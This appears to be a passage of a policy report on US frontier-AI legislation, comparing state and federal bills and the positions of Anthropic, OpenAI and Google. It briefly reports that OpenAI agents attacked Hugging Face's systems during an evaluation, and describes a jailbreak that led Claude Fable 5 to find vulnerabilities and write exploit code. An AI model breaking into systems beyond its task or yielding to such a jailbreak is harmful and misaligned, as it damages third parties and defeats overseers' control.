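The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* says he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of by the danger of their use. It would therefore cover a large model in a harmless setting but not a small one in a dangerous setting. The Chamber had also criticised the use of computing power as a measure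 of risk. This objection is to the coverage threshold and is not an argument against banning unreasonable risk.

### New York passed the standard and then removed it

New York's version was much shorter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model that committed serious crimes without meaningful human involvement. The attorney general could seek an injunction or a fine.

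New York's bill did not create a regulatory board, require outside audits or set rules for cloud companies. Amodei had told Newsom that SB 1047 attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters were slow to remove unnecessary burdens. New York's legislators had removed most of them, so the companies' responses to the bill were clearer evidence of what they thought of the ban.

The Senate passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to its sponsor, Gounardes (2025). AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* gives 19 December as the date it became law, and its summary still describes a prohibition on dangerous deployments. But Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated changes, and the encyclopaedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the "unreasonable risk" clause was removed in those negotiations. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible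 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the law's original article and replaces it.

| | Version passed in June 2025 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | No deployment that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No equivalent ban |
| Safeguards | Developers must prevent unreasonable risk | Developers must describe their safeguards and follow their own framework |
| A company's own use of its models | Subject to the same ban | Developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
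| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Annual revenue over $500 million |

Under the replacement, each large developer writes a framework that defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explains how it reduces the risks. New York can fine a developer that breaks its framework, so the state can enforce a company's promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk. Nobody could enforce such a promise under the Seoul commitments. But the company can choose a lenient threshold, or change it later by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

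The new law retains one condition for operating in New York, which is that a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before deploying a frontier model there. This condition applies whether or not the model is safe, so officials have no clear grounds to act against a developer that meets it and deploys a dangerous model.

Neither text shows who asked Hochul to remove the ban, so neither is enough to blame a particular company. In a September 2026 post, Chris Lehane of OpenAI lists the RAISE Act among the laws his company has supported, but he doesn't say when that support began. In July, in his account of "reverse federalism", he had praised New York for showing that California's approach could work in another state. That praise fits the replacement, which closely follows California's disclosure law, much better than the version with the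 ban.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's proposed substitute

California's second attempt, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury. It does not ban unreasonable risk. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

Late amendments weakened the bill further. One cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year and 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion. Other amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made companies' risk assessments of their internal models confidential, and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that caused harm.

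Anthropic supported the bill, according to the same analysis. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended. The bill set no limit on risk, so removing such a limit was evidently not enough to gain the associations' support.

SB 53 resembles the first half of what Dempsey had requested in 2024, in that companies write their own plans and the state enforces publication and honesty. It lacks the second half, which would have made a developer with an inadequate plan share liability for a catastrophe. Amodei had warned Newsom that under a law requiring only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. Anthropic backed SB 53 anyway, presumably for the reason Amodei later gave, that legislators would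 accept little more than disclosure at the time.

OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat a frontier developer as compliant with California's requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. It made the request in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) on 11 August 2025, a month before the legislature finished work on SB 53. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code, and it had already agreed to work with CAISI.

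Lehane argued that duplicate rules would waste effort and that Chinese competitors would ignore them. He also said that bodies such as CAISI, unlike states, could carry out tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. OpenAI (2025) added in a public post that some of the roughly 1,000 bills in state legislatures could slow innovation without making anyone safer.

Accepting the EU Code would not necessarily have weakened safety, because a signatory has to justify its risk criteria to a regulator, which is more than SB 53 requires. The federal option was much weaker, because Lehane didn't specify what an agreement had to contain. A developer could have met California's requirements by agreeing to let CAISI run a few tests, without publishing the results or promising to fix what CAISI found. Lehane's point about sensitive testing also applies poorly to a law that mostly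 requires companies to publish documents and report incidents.

New York later found a better way to avoid duplicate reports. Its regulator may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A company that then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law. OpenAI's version would have given a company credit for signing an agreement, whether or not the company kept it.

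Lehane did not mention SB 53 by name in the letter, but OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported a year later. Lehane now includes SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", a position the company adopted after trying to stop or change the bill.

### Two Illinois bills

Illinois went further than California in 2026 with SB 315, which requires an independent check of key disclosures. OpenAI supported the bill, and Lehane described it in July as a complement to the California and New York laws. The check would make it harder for a developer to exaggerate its precautions, but on Lehane's description the auditor verifies what a company has disclosed and does not decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

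Fortune reported in 2026 that OpenAI backed, and Anthropic opposed, a separate Illinois bill that would create a shield from liability for some catastrophic harms. Lehane's July and September posts list several state laws and bills that OpenAI supports but don't mention this one, so they neither confirm nor contradict the report.

If the report is right, Anthropic was being consistent. In 2024 it had argued that liability should take the place of a regulator until safety science matured, and a shield would have removed much of the pressure that liability puts on developers. The report is awkward for OpenAI but does not plainly contradict its June 2026 blueprint, which opposes "blanket" protection from liability. A shield for some harms might not be blanket protection. But OpenAI's proposals rely on liability most for catastrophes, since CAISI would have no power to stop a release.

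### OpenAI asks California for more

On 21 August 2026, a year after proposing alternatives to California's rules, OpenAI called for stricter rules in a LinkedIn post. It said SB 53 should require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the request came a month after OpenAI learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

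That attack showed a weakness in laws that cover only incidents in which people are hurt, because a swarm of agents can break into another company's systems without injuring anyone. Under New York's replacement law, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Assembly's analysis describes a similar narrowing of SB 53. New York does cover some models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was therefore asking California to regulate a danger that the state's law largely did not cover.

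OpenAI said its new safeguards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Even if the proposed duties would also protect incumbents from competition, the request has some value as a commitment, because a company can quietly drop voluntary monitoring when it becomes inconvenient but would have to persuade the legislature before dropping monitoring required by law.

On 9 September, Lehane endorsed four more California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules on their independence and accountability. The other two covered children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane said OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four in the past, but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He did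 not say which ones.

This was a noticeable change from July, when he warned against "policy creep" and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. In September he still preferred federal rules for independent assessment, but thought California could help until Congress acted. The endorsements deserve less credit because they came after all four bills had passed the legislature, when OpenAI's support could affect Newsom's decision but not the bills' contents.

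SB 813 and AB 1405 could make a future limit on risk easier to enforce, though as Lehane describes them, neither bill sets one. Qualified assessors with no stake in the result would help a court decide whether a developer had exceeded the limit. Under SB 1047, auditors would have had to assess reasonable care before anyone had established who was qualified to do so, which was one of Amodei's worries.

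### Support for disclosure without a limit

The companies clearly endorsed only duties to disclose, report and submit to audits. Anthropic came closest to supporting a legislated limit when it told Newsom that the amended SB 1047 was probably worth having, but it still asked the state to show restraint in using its power to act before harm occurred.

Anthropic's stated reason, that safety science was too young, explains its conduct in 2024 fairly well. The company now thinks the dangers are serious enough to justify a government power to block models, so it would be inconsistent to oppose a new "unreasonable risk" clause merely because best practices are still developing. It could still reasonably insist on safeguards against political abuse.

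OpenAI's main reason was that frontier safety belongs to the federal government. In July 2026 Lehane said the essential elements of a state law were a published framework with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He added that states should not manage significant national security risks. That could justify keeping a ban out of state law, but not out of federal law. OpenAI's own federal blueprint has no equivalent of the "unreasonable risk" standard, so federalism can't be the whole explanation. The company's general objection to a gatekeeper probably matters more, though a court applying a statutory standard is a different kind of gatekeeper from an agency that must approve every release.

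Google's own position on the later bills is unclear. Apart from the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, none of those bills would have forced a company to say whether it accepts a legal limit on the risk it may impose, so the positions in the last five rows of the table are less informative than those on SB 1047.

| Bill | Limit on risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
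| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | No release if the risk is "unreasonable" | Thought benefits likely exceeded costs, after amendments | Opposed | Wrote to express concern | Newsom vetoed it |
| RAISE Act (New York, June 2025 version) | No deployment if the risk is "unreasonable" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Became law, but New York replaced the text |
| RAISE Act (replacement) | None, and developers define their own thresholds | Unclear | Supported | Unclear | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
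| SB 53 (California, 2025) | None | Supported | Lobbied against it, then supported it | Unclear | Law |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | None in Lehane's description | Unclear | Supported | Unclear | Law |
| Liability bill (Illinois, 2026) | None, and it would have reduced liability | Reportedly opposed | Reportedly backed | Unclear | Unclear |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) | None in Lehane's description | Unclear | Supported after they passed | Unclear | Awaiting Newsom's decision on 9 September 2026 |

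## What the companies did about federal bills and elections

What a call for federal risk thresholds would achieve depends largely on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. A company can say it wants "federal rules" whether it wants Congress to replace weaker state laws with a federal limit on risk or only to displace the state laws. If no federal standard follows, no government sets a threshold and developers go back to deciding for themselves.

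There is a reasonable argument for preempting state rules, but it only works if a federal rule exists to replace them. Developers sell the same frontier model in every state, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for all the others, whose voters had no say in it. Complying with different definitions and deadlines also costs money without necessarily making anyone safer.

### Preemption with nothing in return

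In March 2025, responding to the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed relief from state AI bills for developers who voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. This would have replaced legal duties with a voluntary arrangement, much like the federal option OpenAI offered California that August. Anthropic's March submission asked, among other things, for the federal government to be better able to test models for national security risks.

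Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws through a provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 budget package. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Anthropic had lobbied against the moratorium. Amodei later complained that it blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative". In the same statement, he wrote that a uniform federal approach is better than a patchwork of state laws. He also wrote that Anthropic supported SB 53, California's disclosure law, because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He therefore objected to the lack of a federal standard, a position Anthropic has held fairly consistently since.

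In December 2025 President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order instead. The order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a state that expects to lose money for rural internet may decide not to pass one. Broadband Breakfast reports that the technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. The order set no limit on risk to replace the state laws it discouraged.

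### The terms each company stated in June 2026

On 10 June 2026, as Trump was urging Congress to override state AI rules, Anthropic told Congress not to block those rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Anthropic's framework specifies that preemption should be narrow and that the federal law should be at least as strong as the framework.

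OpenAI's blueprint also pairs preemption of state frontier-safety laws with federal duties. This is considerably better than what OpenAI asked for in March 2025, because the duties would be legally binding. But the blueprint doesn't make preemption depend on the federal system working, which is why Fatima Faisal Khan feared that years could pass after preemption before that system worked.

Anthropic and OpenAI also approached state legislation differently in the meantime. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told Politico that the company looks for legislation that "meaningfully raises the bar on safety". OpenAI seeks to align the states around a common baseline through "reverse federalism". *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports both positions, and adds that Anthropic was the first major lab to endorse Illinois's SB 315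 and backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts.

OpenAI's approach makes preemption easy to accept, since a federal law that copies the baseline would take little away from any state. Under Anthropic's approach, each new state law adds to what a federal deal would have to include in exchange for preemption. Anthropic might favor that as safety policy, and it also gives a company that wants a strong federal law leverage in negotiations.

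### The Great American AI Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft, was the first serious federal proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026. Four other members, two from each party, joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

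Under the draft, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors to check compliance every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would get a permanent legal basis and $300 million over three years.

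In exchange, states could no longer regulate how developers build models, although they could still regulate how people use them. Both the restriction on states and the transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The deadline is a sensible way to make Congress revisit the subject, but if Congress deadlocked, states would regain the power to regulate development after three years of gaining no experience with it.

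Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward* quotes her and cites a poll in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed weakening state laws on catastrophic risk. The question asked about "efforts to weaken" those laws, which probably raised both figures. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists groups representing industry among the draft's opponents, along with civil society and labour. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House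 had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

The draft would have had to pass through as many as eight committees, so its drafters split it up. The parts on subjects such as research cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as a separate bill.

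### What the FRONTIER Act means by acceptable risk

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Unlike the companies' proposals, it defines how much risk is acceptable. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is a 3 on the specificity scale, a standard stated in words.

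The standard would apply to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, including for models that the developer uses only internally. Before licensing a verifier, a new under secretary for AI security would have to find that every element of its plan, including its proposed way of weighing benefits against risks, was adequate to ensure acceptable levels of risk.

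Weighing benefits against risks can permit a great deal of danger. In the earlier example, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 50 people and does $1 billion in damage. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the attack would cost $1.5 billion, so the expected harm is $1.5 million a year. A model worth $1 billion a year to its users would easily pass this test. It would still pass if the chance of an attack rose to one in two, because the expected harm would then be $750 million a year.

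The test is much stricter for the largest disasters. An epidemic that killed 10 million people would count as a loss of $100 trillion, so a model with $1 billion in yearly benefits could carry a risk of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. But a model with $100 billion in yearly benefits could carry a risk of 1 in 1,000. The most commercially successful developers would be allowed the most risk, although the people at risk from an epidemic are mostly not the people who benefit from the model.

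The bill doesn't require a verifier to convert everything into money, and a verifier could give extra weight to disasters. Regulations could also rule out the worst outcomes. But a standard that compares total benefits with total risk doesn't require anyone to consider whether a cheap safeguard would reduce the risk further, which is the main question under ALARP. It also has no upper limit on risk like the one the nuclear industry uses.

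Enforcement is weaker than the definition suggests. A developer that a verifier finds falling short must report what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill sets fines for developers that refuse access, skip reports or lie in them. It doesn't expressly set a fine for leaving a serious weakness unfixed, though it requires the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

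Smaller frontier developers would have lighter duties. One that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that it followed it. The framework would identify the "risk thresholds" the developer uses to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability, which this report calls capability thresholds. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became much cheaper to train.

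### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers development and internal use as well as release, so it could have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A developer that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

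An order would work as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts for at most 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem and to be heard, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary, who has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, decides the matter within 30 days of the request.
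3. The secretary can then issue a final order, based on a written finding. It lasts for 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, including the words "foreseeable and material". Read literally, a danger that is present now qualifies even if the disaster isn't close. A secretary could argue that the model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack qualifies today, if 1 in 1,000 is "material". A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly. Either way, the test for stopping a model doesn't mention benefits, unlike the test that verifiers apply, so a model could conceivably pass one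 and fail the other.

A secretary could use this power to block even if the developer and its verifier both called the risk low. That removes the main weakness of Anthropic's "cabined discretion" but creates the danger that option was meant to prevent. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and the secretary who issued the order would also decide the hearing. A developer whose model brings in $20 billion a year would lose about $2.5 billion during a 45-day suspension, whether or not the order was justified.

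The bill protects developers in other ways. The secretary would have to tell Congress about each order within three days and state the conditions for lifting it, and couldn't keep issuing provisional orders on the same facts. Most importantly, no other federal official, "including the President", could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and any such restriction would be unenforceable. An official could perhaps avoid this clause by giving another reason for a restriction, such as espionage. Several legislators had treated the administration's June export controls on Anthropic's models as a chance to reclaim authority over AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

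### What the states would lose

The July bill's preemption is narrower than the June draft's. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, third-party audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the preemption targets. The governor of Illinois had signed SB 315 only 17 days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill.

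| Measure | What states would lose | What federal law would require instead | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Power to enforce AI laws | Nothing | 10 years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Possibly broadband money, if Commerce finds their AI laws onerous | Nothing | No fixed term in published accounts |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Power to regulate how developers build models | Safety frameworks and audits | 3 years, unless renewed |
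| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Power to require disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | Safety frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders | No expiry date |

Preemption under the bill is risky because state requirements could end before federal ones began. The bill sets no later date for preemption, so it would presumably begin when the bill became law, but developers would have a year from then to publish a safety framework. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, states might have to stop enforcing their framework requirements that day, and no federal one would apply until 1 January 2028. Verification would start even later, because Commerce would have until the end of June 2027 to write the licensing rules for verifiers, and very large developers would have a year from the first licence to hire one. During the gap, the secretary's emergency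 power and the duty to publish a report with each new model would apply, but nobody would routinely check the companies' safeguards. Congress could solve this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

None of the three preempted areas clearly covers a plain ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk, like the bans in California's SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act. A state might therefore lose its disclosure law and still be able to pass a limit on risk. Developers would argue that such a limit conflicts with the federal standard, and a court might agree. The June draft's broader freeze on laws about how developers build models would have left states much less room to pass such a limit.

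*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, defends the single standard as a way to avoid a patchwork. It also quotes one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, calling the bill "not perfect" and only a first step. The bill doesn't commit Congress to further legislation, and if none passed, states would still have lost their powers in the three areas.

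### How the bills compare with what the companies wanted

TechNet, one of the trade associations that had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, was friendlier to federal legislation, calling the June draft a "constructive starting point" in its comments on the FRONTIER Act. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praised the July bill for creating a competitive market of verifiers, in comments collected by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill improved on the June draft but objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

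The developers' own proposals are the best evidence of where they stand on the bill's main provisions. Judging by those proposals, the bill does not fully suit either Anthropic or OpenAI.

Anthropic would accept preemption if the federal law were at least as strong as its framework, and the FRONTIER Act is stronger in some respects and weaker in others. It is stronger in that the government would license the evaluators, define acceptable risk and be able to act on its own finding. It is weaker in that it covers only models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, ten times Anthropic's figure. Only the very largest developers would need an assessment of whether their safeguards are adequate, whereas Anthropic wants one for every developer its framework covers. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out automated AI research, one of Anthropic's four categories.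 A company could honestly conclude either that the bill meets Anthropic's condition or that it doesn't, which is a weakness in the condition.

Anthropic has changed its position on how much power the secretary should have. Its autumn draft bill, like the FRONTIER Act, gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but it leaves the decision to order a suspension to a judge rather than the secretary. Anthropic was therefore asking for a narrower power than the one already before the House, while Amodei was publicly calling for stronger regulation. A judge would be a good protection against a vindictive secretary, and a court can act within hours when it has to, so the difference may matter less in a true emergency than in a doubtful case. In his November essay, Amodei then asked for a wider power, which would let the authorities stop training or release over an unacceptable risk even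 if it was not imminent.

The FRONTIER Act is consistent with part of OpenAI's argument against a gatekeeper, because developers wouldn't need permission for ordinary releases and the secretary could intervene only over an imminent risk. But it conflicts with the idea that the developer always has the final decision. Lehane said in September that OpenAI would support federal proposals it wouldn't have designed, so the company could accept a power like the secretary's, though he didn't ask for one in that statement.

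In its compulsory stage, Hassabis's standards body would go further than the FRONTIER Act, because a model would have to pass tests before sale. Under the bill, a developer could release a model and receive the verifier's criticism months later.

### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to federal disclosures reported in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Both amounts were records for the companies, which barely had a presence in Washington a few years earlier. At that rate they would spend $6.4 million and $4 million in a full year, which is small for companies of their size.

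These sums show that the companies care more about Congress than they used to, but they don't show what the companies asked for. Part of Anthropic's spending in 2025 went to opposing the moratorium, for example, while another company could spend the same amount supporting one.

Election spending better shows which way the companies are pushing, as long as company money is counted separately from executives' personal gifts. The best-known committee on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which wants a single national policy instead of a patchwork of state laws. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman gave his own money, so his gifts don't commit OpenAI to anything. When Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, the committee campaigned against him, which served as a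 warning to other state legislators regardless of what OpenAI thought of the law.

Anthropic gave company money to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This is a clearer signal than Brockman's gifts because the company chose to spend its money on electing people who might regulate it. The gift could also have been an attempt to buy goodwill from future regulators. One of the group's leaders is Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a critic of the companies' proposals.

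### Where the bills stand after the midterms

The FRONTIER Act made little progress before the election. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to committee on the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN, and the House was about to recess until after the midterms. More than 100 Democrats asked him to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. Obernolte told an industry conference that month that he hoped for a hearing in November, and said the pieces of the package could be combined for a floor vote in December.

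Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which changed who would write the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. It is unclear whether the November hearing took place.

Trahan's new version would reportedly displace only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. This resembles what Amodei asked for in November and would replace the ceiling Haworth complained about with a floor. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which would fill the gap in the July bill's coverage of automated research. It would preempt less state law than OpenAI's blueprint asked for.

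Members of Congress are also promoting several competing approaches. The FRONTIER Act had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors in mid-November, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an outlook by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply at a later stage than the FRONTIER Act, letting the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards, with independent bodies verifying compliance and fines for violations. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced their ban on superintelligence in both chambers.

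The result is limited evidence of how voters view catastrophic risks from AI. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so some may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than the risk of an engineered epidemic.

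A bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 has to be reintroduced in the next one. Senate Democrats would then need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republicans, and House Democrats would need about 31 if every member voted. That gives the administration and moderate Republicans considerable influence over the final text, and they are the most likely to want strong preemption back in exchange for their support.

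The states don't face the same obstacle. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. A federal floor would leave state laws in force, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would override any new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties that states put on developers.

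## How the companies acted when Washington restricted their models

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for federal law, and that same month the Trump administration restricted new models from both. Officials had no statute written for the purpose and cited no public threshold. The government was therefore using the kind of authority the companies had said it should have, but without the rules they wanted.

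### A voluntary review with a classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to design a voluntary framework for developers. As part of the measurement process, the director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model qualified, give the government access to it, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who would get it early.

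The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to those partners. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and other press reports describe this as 30 days before public release. Under the actual wording, officials see the model before the first outside partners do, so the public may have to wait longer. But 30 days is a maximum, as in Hassabis's plan, so a developer could take part while allowing a much shorter review.

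The government did set a threshold here, but it is a capability threshold that determines which models officials examine. It doesn't require anyone to find that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence. The government's power was at the "observe" level of the scale used earlier.

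The administration had scrapped an earlier version in May. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, that draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order Trump signed an important step. Their praise is consistent with wanting a government role, and Anthropic had been working with officials on the approach since about late April. But the review was voluntary, so praising it committed them to little. Public support for the 90-day version would have been better evidence that they wanted a government role.

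On 4 August officials showed a draft of the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Forlini reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy makes sense for the tests, but not for the procedure, such as how long a review takes or what happens after a bad result.

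### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

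Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of its kind. The executive order's statement about licensing didn't prevent this, because it limits only what one section of the order authorises.

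The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The letter apparently cited no risk threshold, and the National Security Agency's threshold was not due until August.

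Anthropic complied on the day it received the order and objected publicly. It argued that the technique was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor, and that recalling models for such findings would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It later found in tests that several less capable models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Those results are good evidence that this jailbreak added little danger. But they compare Fable with models already on the market, a baseline that Koessler and colleagues warned about. It can be too lenient. The government's apparent standard, that any known bypass justifies a recall, was too strict. It would expose every developer to recalls if, as Anthropic suspects, no company can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

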